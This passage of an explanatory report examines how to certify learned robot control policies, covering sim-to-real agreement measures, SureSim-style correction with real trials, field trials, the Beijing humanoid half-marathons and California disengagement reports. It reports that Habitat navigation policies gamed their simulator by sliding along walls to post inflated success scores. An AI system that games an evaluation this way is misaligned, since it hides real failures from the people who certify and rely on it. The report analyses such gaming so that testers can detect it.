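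The researchers also tested the baseline on soft, uneven ground with altered feet, and all three copies fell within six seconds. Because they made these changes together, it's unclear which one caused the falls. They designed both tests to demonstrate the advantages of their own training method, so the tests may be unusually hard for the baseline.

Testers can also vary the same factors beyond their training ranges. When Cha and colleagues widened most of TOCABI's ranges by 10%, and the range for friction by more, the baseline's success rate fell from 94.1% to 89.5%. This was a fairly mild test, because if the simulator draws evenly from a range that is 10% wider, about 91% of the values (1/1.1) still come from the original range.

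A stricter test uses only values outside the training range. Lee and Yu (2026) did this for humanoid policies in *PRISM*, with six settings of friction, body mass and load. Their new network design survived 92.5% of ordinary simulated walks, compared with 51% for a standard network, and it also did better at the six new settings.

Some tests differ from the training in only one respect. Ntagkas and colleagues trained their policy on stairs and tested it on separate blocks, where it succeeded in 84.8% of runs, compared with 75.6% and 70.2% for two earlier methods. The blocks were 2 to 9 cm high, well below the 13 cm steps used in training. The result is evidence that the robot can handle new shapes, but not evidence that it can handle greater heights.

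Testing combinations of extreme values can expose weaknesses even when each value is within its training range. Suppose a robot is in most danger when friction is very low, the load is very heavy and the slope is very steep. If the simulator draws each value independently and uniformly from its range, all three land in their most dangerous tenth in one attempt out of 1,000 on average. Training includes such cases, but they barely affect the average performance it maximizes, so it may produce a policy that falls in them. A certifier who understands the robot's physics can choose the most dangerous combinations instead of waiting for random draws to produce them.

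These tests are possible only if developers disclose their training ranges. A robot trained with friction no lower than 0.4 may struggle on Dai and colleagues' slippery floor, but a certifier who doesn't know that limit can't tell whether the test falls outside the training range. Published descriptions are not always precise enough. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz write that they varied body mass by 5% to 20%, but their table of ranges lists increases of up to 30% in the mass of each part. The settings file from the final training run would be better evidence than a written summary.

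Developers should also disclose what they changed after each trial on the real robot. *HuMBLE* (2026), which presents a method for training humanoids, reports that when the final policy was first run on a real Unitree G1, the robot's ankles were too stiff. The team added random terrain roughness to the training to correct this. The change was sensible, but it made the first trial part of the robot's development, so repeating that trial would not be a held-out test.

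### Effects missing from the simulator

No choice of ranges can prepare a policy for an effect that the simulator doesn't model. Cha and colleagues put this mathematically. Changing a simulator's settings has the same effect on the robot as adding some extra torque at its joints. Randomization can therefore cover the difference between the simulator and the real robot only if

the real extra torque is in the set {τ(s, ξ) : ξ within the ranges},

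where s is the robot's current state and τ(s, ξ) is the extra torque that the settings ξ produce. Wider ranges enlarge this set, but the simulator's equations limit what it can contain. If they treat a motor's friction as simpler than it is, for example, no setting reproduces the real friction.

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap in Parallel-Link Leg Mechanisms*, give a concrete case. In some robots, two motors move the leg through connected bars, but many simulators treat the leg as a simple chain of joints. With J₁ and J₂ for the inertia of the two motors, the matrices that relate the acceleration of the joints to torque are

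| | Simulator | Real leg |
|---|---|---|
| Hip | J₁, 0 | J₁ + J₂, J₂ |
| Knee | 0, J₂ | J₂, J₂ |

In the real leg, accelerating the knee produces a torque at the hip. In the simulator, the entry for this effect is zero whatever values J₁ and J₂ take, so randomizing them never exposes the policy to it. When Hong and colleagues added the missing terms, along with corrections for the bars themselves, the average difference between simulated and real walking in a circle fell from 17.3% to 9.9% of the commanded speed.

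Cha and colleagues' own training method adds torques to the robot in each attempt. A small neural network with random weights computes them from the robot's state, which produces a wider variety of errors than the simulator's settings can. No one has to identify the missing effect first. Trained this way, TOCABI succeeded in 98.4% of simulated runs with the widened ranges and stayed upright on the soft ground. With springs in its joints, it kept walking, but at less than half the commanded speed.

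The researchers then had the real robot, with modified feet and extra batteries, walk across a gym mat 6 cm thick. Every copy of the baseline policy fell, while every copy trained with random torques got across. The baseline had walked successfully on the laboratory's floor, which was itself uneven and slippery. A certifier who saw only that result and the baseline's 94.1% success rate in simulation would have had no warning that it would fall on the mat.

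## How well simulated tests predict real failures

TOCABI's falls on the mat are an example of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a policy behaves in a simulator and on the real machine. Developers mostly treat the gap as a problem to solve in training, but for a certifier it is also evidence of how well the simulated test predicts real behavior. If simulated scores do not track real ones, a high simulated score is weak evidence of safety, however many runs went into it. Researchers check this by running several policies in simulation and in reality to see whether those that score better in simulation also do better in reality.

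### Measures of agreement

Most studies report the Pearson correlation. Let sᵢ be policy i's score in simulation, rᵢ its score in reality, and s̄ and r̄ the averages over all policies. Then

correlation = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²).

The Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores is 1 if the pairs of scores lie on a rising straight line and about 0 if they have no linear relation. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their scores, so only the order matters. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of policies that simulation ranks in the right order, minus the share it ranks in the wrong order.

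None of the rank measures reflects how serious a mistake is. Suppose three warehouse robots stop for people in 98%, 96% and 70% of real encounters. A simulator that swaps the top two has a Spearman correlation of 0.5, the same as one that swaps the bottom two, although the second mistake is far more dangerous. Many robot studies therefore also report the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this measure takes the largest real difference in performance between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences across policies. The result is (0.02 + 0.02 + 0) / 3, or about 0.013, for swapping the top two robots, and (0 + 0.26 + 0.26) / 3, or about 0.173, for swapping the bottom two.

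A simulator can score perfectly on all these measures and still be badly wrong about risk. Suppose three robots fail to stop in 10%, 20% and 30% of real encounters but in 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated ones. Both correlations are 1 and the rank violation is 0, yet the simulator understates every robot's failure rate tenfold. Good agreement on these measures can justify choosing one robot over another, but certification usually requires the failure rate itself.

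### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) carried out the foundational study, *Sim2Real Predictivity*, with Habitat, a simulator of building interiors used for a 2019 robot navigation competition. They trained nine policies to drive to a given point, then set up cardboard obstacles in a laboratory room and scanned it in 3D. They ran every policy along the same routes in the scan and in the real room. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, while the simulated runs took under a minute.

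With settings close to the competition's, all but one of the policies reached the goal in nearly every simulated run, but their real success rates varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. One cause was how Habitat handled collisions. A virtual robot that drove into a wall slid along it, whereas the real robot's bumper made it stop. The policies had learned to take shortcuts by sliding along walls. Habitat also measured each slide as a straight line from start to finish, so some routes appeared to pass through walls and were recorded as shorter than the shortest possible route.

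The policies showed scripted competence, which is especially troubling as safety evidence because they earned their high scores by driving into things. A test that counted every wall contact as a failure could have exposed this behavior without a real robot.

Kadian and colleagues then searched for the simulator settings that best predicted the real results. The best had sliding switched off:

| | Competition settings | Best settings found |
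|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for path efficiency | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

The improvement is large, but the researchers measured it on the same nine policies and in the same room that they used to choose the best of 22 settings, so the new correlations are not held-out results. The best setting also had no random error in the robot's movements. Since real robots do move imprecisely, this suggests that the simulator's model of those errors was wrong. Scan quality also mattered, as deleting 5% of the triangles that made up the virtual room lowered the correlation by 23%.

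Sliding was still inflating scores six years later. It remains Habitat's default, and Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025), in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, found that some published work had left it on. One design reached its goal in 83.6% of simulated runs when they trained and tested it with sliding, but in 31.7% when they did both without. The success rate of a design with a pretrained vision system fell much less, from 90.5% to 81.7%. The two designs looked almost equally good with sliding on but were 50 points apart with it off.

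### Recent comparisons with real robots

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) is a useful test because it ran the same five vision-language-action models in three simulators and on a real arm. It covers nine tabletop tasks and 1,115 real trials. The researchers changed the scene's appearance, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects, and averaged the agreement between simulated and real results over these kinds of change.

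| | Spearman correlation | Mean maximum rank violation | Most damaging change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.40 | 0.128 | Layout (new objects not tested) |
| VLA-Arena | 0.575 | 0.060 | Layout |
| REALM | 0.70 | 0.030 | New objects |
| Real arm | – | – | New objects |

The averages combine very different results. VLA-Arena's ranking of the five models matched the real one when the instructions changed, but had no correlation with it when the scene's appearance changed. Some of this difference may be noise, since there were only five real trials for each combination of model, task and kind of change.

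The last column may matter more to a certifier than the correlations. Someone who used VLA-Arena to choose a small number of real trials would concentrate on layouts, although new objects caused the real arm more trouble.

Fine-tuning the models on a few demonstrations from REALM raised its Spearman correlation with real results to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the models' weaknesses in simulation resembled their real ones less than with no fine-tuning, probably because the models had begun to memorize the simulated tasks. If developers fine-tune only the copy that runs in the simulator, the certifier gets results for a different policy from the one on the robot.

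Another way to keep policies from exploiting a simulator is to test only those that have never trained in one. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) did this with 120 simulated tasks and policies fine-tuned on data from real robot arms. It compared their success rates with ratings from RoboArena, which scores policies from head-to-head trials on real robots. The four policies with both kinds of score ranked in the same order, a Spearman correlation of 1.00. However, four policies can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a random ranking would match about 4% of the time. The policies were also fairly easy to separate, since the best succeeded in 28.0% of simulated runs and the worst in 3.4%.

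RoboLab automatically records gripper collisions, dropped objects and attempts to grasp the wrong object, which are more relevant to safety than task success is. But Yang and colleagues compared only overall scores with real-world results and left agreement on individual tasks and movements to later work. Their comparison therefore doesn't show whether a policy that collides often in RoboLab also does so on a real table.

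*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) compared SIMPLER's rankings of five policies with published real-world results and found moderate agreement, with a Kendall's τ of 0.60. If there were no ties, the simulation ordered eight of the ten pairs of policies correctly.

### A second simulator for walking robots

Developers of walking robots often test a policy in a different simulator from the one that trained it. A policy that has adapted to the first simulator's errors should perform worse in the second, which exposes the problem before the policy can damage a real robot. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built such a test for the four-legged Unitree Go2 in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*. To validate it, they took a policy that had done well in training but poorly in reality, and measured how accurately it followed speed commands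 in both simulators and on the real robot. The second simulator's figures differed from the real ones by 0.056 on average, while the training simulator's differed by 0.088.

That check used one policy, so it cannot show whether the test ranks policies correctly. The paper's other results allow a rough comparison for four of them:

| Policy | Simulated score | Sideways pulls survived, out of 20 | Slippery stairs, out of 85 | 30 cm obstacle, out of 20 |
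|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's own | 0.671 | 18 | 85 | 17 |
| CTS | 0.579 | 11 | 18 | 0 |
| HIM | 0.538 | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| DreamWaQ | 0.505 | 7 | 12 | 0 |

The simulated scores rank the policies correctly for pulls but put one pair in the wrong order for stairs. They are much worse at predicting how far apart the policies are. Two policies scored 0.671 and 0.579 in simulation, yet one robot got over an obstacle in 17 of 20 attempts and the other never did. HIM and DreamWaQ also received slower speed commands in the simulated test, so the scores are not fully comparable.

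These real trials count survival, which is a better indicator of safety than most of the robot-arm results. The simulated test's "safety" component measures whether the joints stay within their limits and how much power the motors use. It concerns damage to the robot and involves no people.

### What a high correlation leaves open

Even a very high correlation between simulated and real scores can permit bad choices. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, collected 51 correlations from eleven papers on robot evaluation and calculated the most that someone could lose by choosing the policy with the best simulated score for each task. None of the 51 guarantees a choice within five percentage points of the best. The highest, 0.995, allows a loss of 14.4 points. These are worst cases, so typical losses will be smaller, but a certifier who relies on a correlation alone cannot rule out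 the worst case.

A correlation between simulated and real scores can come from differences between tasks instead of between policies. *H2RBench* (2026) pools 16 combinations of method and task because rankings of only four methods per task are unstable. But if some tasks are easy for every policy and others are hard for every policy, the pooled correlation can be high even if the simulator can't distinguish between policies. Viola recommends publishing the full tables of real and simulated scores, which readers can use to work out the risk of their own decision.

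More simulation can't make up for too few real trials. In four experiments with reported trial counts, the real success rates were so uncertain that even a perfect simulator could not have guaranteed a choice within five percentage points of the best on the full set of tasks.

### Correcting a simulated score with real trials

A certifier who needs the success rate itself can use a few real trials to correct many simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* presented a method for this, SureSim, in October 2025. Testers draw a large number of scenes at random from the conditions of interest, build a simulated copy of each and run the policy in all of them. They then pick some of the scenes at random and run the real robot there too. The estimate is

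real success rate ≈ average simulated result over all scenes + average of (real − simulated) over the paired scenes.

Suppose the robot succeeds in 95% of all simulated scenes. In the paired scenes, it succeeds 94% of the time in simulation and 80% in reality. Simulation overstates success by 14 points in those scenes, so testers subtract 14 points from the overall figure, which gives an estimated real success rate of 95 + (80 − 94) = 81%.

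Statisticians call this technique prediction-powered inference and have used it, for example, to combine a few human classifications of galaxies with many automatic ones. If the paired scenes are a random sample, the simulator's errors cancel out on average, however large they are. SureSim also calculates a range that contains the true average with a stated confidence. A poor simulator only widens this range, as with Chen and Weng's method for the pendulum tests.

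The width depends on whether the robot fails in the same scenes in simulation and reality. In the example, suppose there were 100 pairs and so many other simulated scenes that their average is almost exact. The usual approximation then gives these margins of error at 95% confidence:

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 real trials alone | ±7.8 points |
| Corrected, if every simulated failure is also a real failure | ±6.8 points |
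| Corrected, if simulated and real failures are unrelated | ±9.1 points |

In both corrected cases, the simulated success rate on the pairs is 94%. In the better case, 100 real trials combined with the simulator are as informative as 133 real trials alone, so testers need about a quarter fewer. In the worse case, testers would have done better to ignore the simulator.

The savings in SureSim's own experiments were similar. A robot arm picked up and moved toy kitchen items, with partial credit for incomplete attempts. Each analysis used 60 paired trials.

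| Policy and scenes | Sim-to-real correlation | Average real score | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained only on a tomato, tested on other objects | about 0.7 | 0.25 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.83 | Over 20% |
| π0, three of those positions | −0.05 | 0.98 | None |

In the last case, the real robot almost always succeeded, so there was little variation for simulation to predict. The differences between real and simulated scores varied about twice as much as the real scores did. This should worry certifiers, because a robot nearly ready for certification also fails rarely. Adding simulated runs stops helping beyond a certain point, because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the correction, which comes from the 60 pairs.

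A second study reports a much larger benefit, though part of it is probably luck. *Beyond Binary Success* applied the same correction to three sets of 20 paired trials. For π0.5, the standard deviation of the three estimates fell from 11.5 points to 2.6. However, the simulated and real outcomes matched in only 41 of the 60 pairs. With that many mismatches, the simple form of the correction should produce a standard deviation of about 12 points, slightly worse than the 10 expected from 20 real trials alone. Three estimates are too few to show that the correction does so much better than that.

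### Scenes and harms outside the sample

SureSim's guarantee, like the bound for a clean record, covers only the mix of scenes from which testers draw at random. The researchers could not draw all their own scenes this way. They had about 120 real objects and took the additional simulated ones from a similar but separate collection.

Agreement on average success is also weak evidence that a simulator can predict rare harms. Viola cites John Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884, which were 96.6% correct. Critics pointed out that Finley could have been right 98.2% of the time by never forecasting a tornado. Similarly, if a robot hits someone in one real encounter in a thousand, a simulator that never produces a collision matches reality in 99.9% of encounters.

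Paired trials are unlikely to reveal the problem. In 100 pairs, the robot would hit nobody with probability 0.999^100, or about 90%, and the correction would then be zero. More generally,

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + share of scenes where only the real robot fails.

If n paired trials include no case where the robot hits someone in reality but not in simulation, the 3/n rule puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of such cases at about 3/n. Unless testers can justify further assumptions about the simulator's errors, they would therefore need about 3,000 real trials to show that the robot hits someone in at most one encounter in a thousand, even with unlimited simulation and no simulated collisions. They would need about the same number without a simulator.

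Simulation can still help testers choose which scenes to stage with a real robot. If the robot fails in simulation when someone steps out from behind a shelf, testers can stage that scene with a dummy and see whether the robot really fails. They can also compare measures that are more informative than hits and misses, for example how far from the person the robot stops. If it stops half a meter closer in reality than in simulation, that is a warning even when there is no collision. SureSim can use such measures if they have fixed limits, but it estimates the average distance, and a collision depends on the shortest.

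### A new policy needs new real trials

The 14-point correction in the example applies only to one policy. An update to that policy might succeed in 96% of simulated scenes because, like the policies in Habitat, it has learned to exploit the simulator. Its real success rate could be 60%, but a tester who reused the old correction would report 82%.

Even for an unchanged policy, how well simulation agrees with reality depends on the scenes. In the SureSim experiments, leaving out one of π0's four starting positions eliminated the correlation, which had been 0.59. In the results published with the SIMPLER simulator, its correlations with reality were between 0.83 and 0.94, by Viola's calculation, but the correlation was 0.45 against later real trials from another project, AutoEval. Using SIMPLER to pick a policy for each AutoEval task would have lost an average of 41.5 points compared with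 the best choices, while using the best overall policy for every task would have lost 25.5.

The number of policies tested also limits how far a validation extends to new ones. Viola proves that a 95% guarantee about choosing between the tested policies and a new one can be informative in every case only if the validation included at least 19 policies. This holds even under the generous assumption that the new policy is statistically a draw from the same pool as the others. The robot studies in that analysis included at most eight policies.

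### Learned video simulators

Some developers now replace the physics simulator with a neural network trained on recordings. It takes a camera image and the robot's next commands and generates video of what would happen. New scenes are much quicker to set up this way, since nobody has to build objects or measure friction. Viola reports correlations with real task success of 0.785 and 0.832 for two such systems, WorldGym and Ctrl-World. For instruction following, Ctrl-World's correlation was 0.968. Each comparison covered only three policies.

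These correlations are within the range of those for physics simulators, but they do not show whether the videos contain the collisions that a real robot would have. The SureSim paper warns that video models can still invent events and struggle to reproduce real physics. A model trained on recordings with few accidents might generate a near miss where a real robot would hit someone. To check for this, testers could stage collisions between a real robot and a dummy, give the video model the same starting images and commands, and count how often the generated robot makes contact too.

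## Field trials in places the robot has not seen

Correcting a simulator requires real trials, and many developers run those in their own laboratories. Physical Intelligence, the company behind the robot policy π0.5, writes that even impressive robot demonstrations are typically designed for one environment, often with training data from the same scene. A field trial moves the robot to a forest, a cave or a stranger's kitchen, where nobody has arranged the floor and lighting for it. The trial can provide evidence of general competence, but only if the place is new to the robot and its developers.

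### What makes a field trial a held-out test

The maker of the warehouse robot might test it in a second warehouse to show that it stops for people there too. The trial proves little if the maker picked a building with the same floor and the same yellow vests. Someone else should choose the site, ideally at random from all the sites in the operating domain. The maker should also freeze the software before learning which site it is. Otherwise the maker could spend a week adjusting the robot to the new building, and the robot might then pass only because it has scripted competence for two warehouses.

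The first attempt at each site should count. If the robot fails to detect a worker on Monday, and the maker fixes the fault and reports only Tuesday's run, the result comes from a robot that has already been tested and corrected at that site.

Testers should also report every human intervention and the reason for it. If a person steers the robot around a puddle, the result makes the robot look more competent than it is. The reason matters because catching a robot as it falls may prevent an injury that would happen in normal use, whereas changing a battery probably doesn't.

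The trial needs many sites, since runs in the same building tend to turn out alike. If a robot passes at three randomly chosen sites, the tester can be 95% confident only that it would fail at no more than 63% of all sites. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 sites without a failure.

### Four-legged robots outdoors

Before 2020, researchers had mostly tested learned walking controllers on laboratory floors. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues took the four-legged robot ANYmal through mud, snow, loose rubble, thick vegetation and running water. They had trained its controller in a simulator with only rigid ground, so soft and crumbling surfaces were new to it. Robots of the same generation ran the same controller at every site without tuning. In a forest, the learned controller never failed, while an older conventional controller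 often failed on loose branches, vegetation and mud.

This is good evidence of general competence at walking, but the researchers chose the terrain. They also point out that the controller, which has no cameras and works by feel, would walk off a cliff if commanded to. It controls only how the legs move, and its directions come from a person or a separate navigation program. A trial with sensible people giving the directions is unlikely to expose this danger.

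In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave ANYmal a map of the ground around it, built from its own sensor data. They took it on a 2.2 km hiking loop on the Etzel, a Swiss mountain, with 120 m of climbing and slopes of up to 38%. The robot finished in 78 minutes, close to the 76 minutes a hiking planner suggests for people, and never fell. The team stopped to reattach one of the robot's shoes and change its batteries. One passage in the paper nevertheless describes the hike as completed "without any human help," so readers of such reports need to know what counts as help.

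The researchers chose this route too, and it was only one trail. Even if falls occur at a constant rate, 2.2 km without a fall is compatible with an average of one about every 730 m.

Miki and colleagues' outdoor trials revealed more about conditions that a written operating domain might omit. The robot's sensors registered a shiny metal floor as a trench and overhanging branches as tall obstacles, and snow left its map empty. When the map was wrong, the robot coped by relying on feel. But Miki and colleagues warn that it assumes the ground continues where it cannot see, so it might step off a hidden edge.

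### The DARPA challenges

The defense research agency DARPA has run competitions on its own courses, so the developers do not choose the site. At the finals of the DARPA Robotics Challenge in 2015, remotely operated robots, most of them humanoid, had to drive a vehicle, open a door, turn a valve and climb stairs, and several fell. The teams knew all but one of the tasks in advance. Each team had two runs and kept its better score, so the final ranking was not based on first attempts alone.

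The later Subterranean Challenge sent robots to map and search tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves. Operators could send commands but not touch the robots. Lee and colleagues report that their controller drove two ANYmals in four 60-minute missions without a failure. Miki and colleagues' controller drove four ANYmals more than 1,700 m across all three kinds of course without a fall, and their team won the finals.

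Among these legged trials, the underground ones come closest to a held-out test, because an outside body set the course and banned physical help. But they covered few courses, and the teams knew what kinds of terrain to expect. A robot that falls about every 570 m on average could also have covered the 1,700 m without falling. Nor does a clean record in the field mean that a robot is hard to topple. Shi and colleagues made an ANYmal lose its balance on flat ground while it was running a controller that a winning team had used in the underground competition.

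Frey and colleagues wrote in 2026 that certifying the safety of legged robots' control policies was still an open problem. They saw a substantial gap between what these robots can do in practice and what anyone can formally guarantee.

### Humanoid half-marathons in Beijing

Humanoid robots have twice raced over 21 km of roads and parkland in Beijing, in April 2025 and April 2026. The results improved greatly, though many of the robots had human help:

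| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | 21 | 102 |
| Finished | 6 (29%) | 47 (46%) |
| Remote control | Operators guided most robots throughout | About 60% of entrants, 62% of finishers |
| Winning time | 2 h 40 min | 50 min |

Semafor's *Robots compete in Beijing half marathon* (2025) is the source for the 2025 finishers. Only four of them met the four-hour limit, according to The Star's *China’s first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025). China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) describes how much guidance the robots needed in 2025. Globeistan's *Humanoid robot wins half marathon*, which cites official data, is the source for the 2026 finishers.

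The winner in 2025 fell once and needed three battery changes. Fortune reports that a person ran ahead of it with a signaling device on his lower back. If the robot steered by that device, its navigation was scripted competence, because it would have had nothing to follow without the runner. Smithsonian Magazine reports that teams could replace a whole robot during the race if they took a time penalty. It quotes the roboticist Alan Fern, who called the event "more of a hardware endurance demonstration" than one of artificial intelligence.

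In 2026, the organizers let teams choose between remote control and autonomous navigation, and multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2. About 40% of teams chose autonomy, according to China Daily (2026). Of those roughly 41 teams, 18 finished (44%), compared with 29 of the roughly 61 teams using remote control (48%). Autonomous robots therefore completed the course about as often as remotely controlled ones. A remotely controlled robot crossed the line first, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, according to DW, but the multiplier raised its time to about 58 minutes, so it did not win.

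The official winner, an autonomous robot, hit a barricade and fell during the final sprint, and finished only after staff had adjusted it, according to China Daily's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half marathon*. The race result is a victory in record time, but a safety report would list a collision, a fall and a physical intervention. Conversely, a robot that stops at the roadside with an empty battery does not finish the race but may have failed safely.

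The course was not new to the robots either. Beijing Municipal Government's *Race to Start This Weekend! Robot Runners Gear up with Night Training* (2026) reports that more than 70 teams rehearsed over the full official distance a week before the race and could then fine-tune their robots. On race day, a robot that had memorized the route might look the same as one that could follow any road. Robots and human runners also had separate lanes, so the race provides almost no evidence about how the robots behave among people.

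Beijing Daily's *北京亦庄人形机器人半马全球招募正式启动* (2026) gives 18 April 2027 as the date of the next Beijing Yizhuang humanoid robot half marathon. The organizers could make part of the race a held-out test by adding a stretch that no team has seen, requiring teams to freeze their software beforehand, and publishing every fall and intervention.

### A robot arm in new homes

*π0.5* (2025), the paper that introduced Physical Intelligence's policy, tested two-armed wheeled robots on tidying kitchens and bedrooms. The policy learned from about 400 hours of recordings of such robots in roughly 100 homes, along with data from other robots and the web. In three real homes outside the training set, the robots put dishes in sinks, items in drawers and clothes in laundry baskets. The researchers ran ten trials of each task in each home, scored each trial by roughly the share of steps completed, and reported consistent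 success.

To find out how much the number of training homes matters, the researchers trained copies of the policy on robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each copy trained on the same number of distinct examples, so any advantage of having more locations came from variety, not from more data. They then tested the copies in mock homes new to all of them. Performance generally rose with the number of locations.

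They also trained a control copy on data from the test homes themselves. The copy trained in 104 other locations did about as well. This comparison measures

dependence on a familiar setting = score when trained in the test home − score when trained elsewhere,

with both scores measured in the test home. It is the cleanest measure here of how much a policy owes to its setting, because the home, the tasks and the robot stay the same and only the policy's familiarity with the home changes.

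Without such a control, a tester can't distinguish an unfamiliar home from a difficult one. Suppose a robot completes 90% of its chores in a training home and 60% in a new one. If a copy trained in the new home also completes 60%, the new home is probably just harder. If the copy completes 90%, the whole 30-point drop comes from unfamiliarity. Many perturbation tests have the same problem. For example, when Fei and colleagues moved the camera twice as far from the table, the policy's view became both unfamiliar and less detailed.

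"About as well" is imprecise when trials are few. If each copy had 40 trials and averaged 80%, the difference between their scores would have a margin of error of up to about 18 points. The control also has to be strong. If it had too little data from the test homes, it would do badly and make the policy trained elsewhere look more general than it is. Leaving out other data can weaken it too. Another copy that trained in the test homes, but without the data from other robots and the web, did significantly worse than the full control.

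This finding seems to conflict with the simulated LIBERO tests, where π0.5's success rate fell to 25.7% when objects were moved. The training data probably explains the difference. Developers usually tune policies for LIBERO on demonstrations of a few fixed scenes, whereas the copy that did well in new homes was trained on data from 104 locations. This is another reason for a certificate to name the exact trained copy.

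Physical Intelligence chose the real homes and set up the mock ones, so the trial was not independent. It scored chores but not safety, so a robot could knock over a child and still get full marks for the dishes. The control system also had no separate collision detection.

### How new a test really is

A developer may call a kitchen "unseen" because the robot has never been there, even if its training data include a nearly identical one. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (Gao, Sadigh and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a method for checking how much a test task differs from the training data. RADAR searches the training data for the examples most similar to the task. An AI model that can interpret images then compares these examples with the task and classifies the task as already covered by the training data, new only in appearance, or requiring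 new movements.

With the best model for each task, RADAR assigned the right class in 92.5% of cases for picking up and placing objects, 72.8% for unzipping a lunch bag and 64.3% for folding a dress. Its errors can make a test look easier than it is. On the lunch bag task, for example, the model with the best overall accuracy recognized a need for new movements only 54% of the time.

RADAR can also expose mistakes in human labels. In an existing benchmark, it found people in the background of some scenes that researchers had classed as covered by the training data. Such mistakes matter for safety because a robot that has practiced only in empty rooms may behave differently when someone walks in. But a certifier can run this check only if the developer provides access to the training data.

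### Choosing which conditions to test

Even one kitchen has too many combinations of counter height, lighting and object position to test them all. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which combinations to test. The researchers had a real robot arm running the policy π0 pick up a block, set a cup upright and put a block in a lidded pot. They varied the objects' positions on an 11-by-11 grid, the height of the table and the position of a camera. For comparison, they tested every feasible combination, which took 2,331 trials of about a minute each.

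The method begins with 30 random trials. A statistical model then predicts the robot's score for every untested combination and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The tester runs the combination that is expected to give the most information, updates the model with the result and repeats the process. Liao and colleagues simulated this procedure using their recorded results. In simulations limited to 100 trials, it typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials than random testing to reach the same accuracy.

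Object position affected performance most, followed by camera position and then table height. This ranking depends on how far the researchers moved each one, which was about 6 inches for the objects, 2.5 feet for the camera and only 1 inch for the table. A certifier should match the size of each change to what happens in deployment.

When two factors changed together, the losses roughly added up. For example, if each change alone lowered a score from 100% to 80%, both together would lower it to about 60%. This is slightly below the 64% expected if the effects were independent, which agrees with Fei and colleagues' results in simulation.

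Trials chosen this way are not a random sample, so a certifier can't apply the 3/n rule to them. The predictions also depend on the statistical model being right about untested combinations. A certifier could use the method to find weak spots and then draw a separate random sample to calculate a failure rate. Neither step covers factors that nobody listed. Liao and colleagues worked in one setup and scored progress on the task. Safety testing would need a different score, such as the force of any contact with a dummy's hand.

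### Few sites, selected videos and rare harms

Visiting dozens of homes or forests is expensive, so most field trials cover only a few. Sharing the work among laboratories can help. Gao and colleagues describe RoboArena, which supplied the real-robot ratings used to check the RoboLab simulator, as a crowd-sourced platform. With many evaluators, no single developer has to choose all the scenes. But RoboArena's ratings compare two policies head to head, so they don't measure how often either would hurt someone.

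Published videos can also leave out the sites where a robot failed. If a robot works in half of all homes, it has a 12.5% chance of succeeding in three out of three homes chosen in advance. But a company that tries six homes has a 66% chance of getting at least three successes to publish. To prevent this, testers can publish the list of sites before the trial and report the result from every one. Failures are easier to count in races because the number of entrants is public, so anyone can work out that 55 of the 102 teams in Beijing did not finish in 2026.

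Averages can also leave out failures. In Lee and colleagues' outdoor comparison, an operator reset the older controller whenever it failed, and its published speeds cover only the stretches it walked without failing. The researchers disclose this, and the omission favors the older controller rather than their own.

Rare injuries are the hardest to measure. Testers would need about 3,000 km without an injury to show with 95% confidence that a four-legged robot injures a passerby no more than once per 1,000 km. At the pace of the Etzel hike, that would take 74 days of nonstop walking, and kilometers on an empty trail would reveal little about the risk to passersby. Testers can learn more from each kilometer by also recording events more common than injuries, such as stumbles, close passes and moments when a person had to take over.

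## Disengagement reports from self-driving car tests

From 2014 until 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars there to report every disengagement, meaning a switch from automated to human driving because of a failure or for safety. A car may have few disengagements because it drives well in general, because it is adapted to its test streets, or because those streets are easy. Readers can't tell which from the published reports, yet commentators have used the counts to rank companies.

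### What companies had to report

The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as any time autonomous mode ended because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately. For driverless cars, the definition covered any time someone had to switch the technology off to protect the car, its occupants or the public.

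Every company with a permit to test on public roads filed a report each year. For each disengagement, the report gave the type of road, who or what had ended automated driving, and a plain-language description of the cause. It also gave the miles each car had driven in autonomous mode each month, but did not break them down by road type. A reader could therefore learn that a company had 30 disengagements on freeways, but not whether its cars had driven 3,000 freeway miles or 300,000.

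Companies did not have to report tests in simulation, on private roads or in other states. They also did not have to report disengagements under deployment permits, which let them offer rides to the public for money. This exemption came to cover most of the driving. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to a background paper for legislators, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). All companies together logged about 23 million test miles in the three reporting years that roughly match that period.

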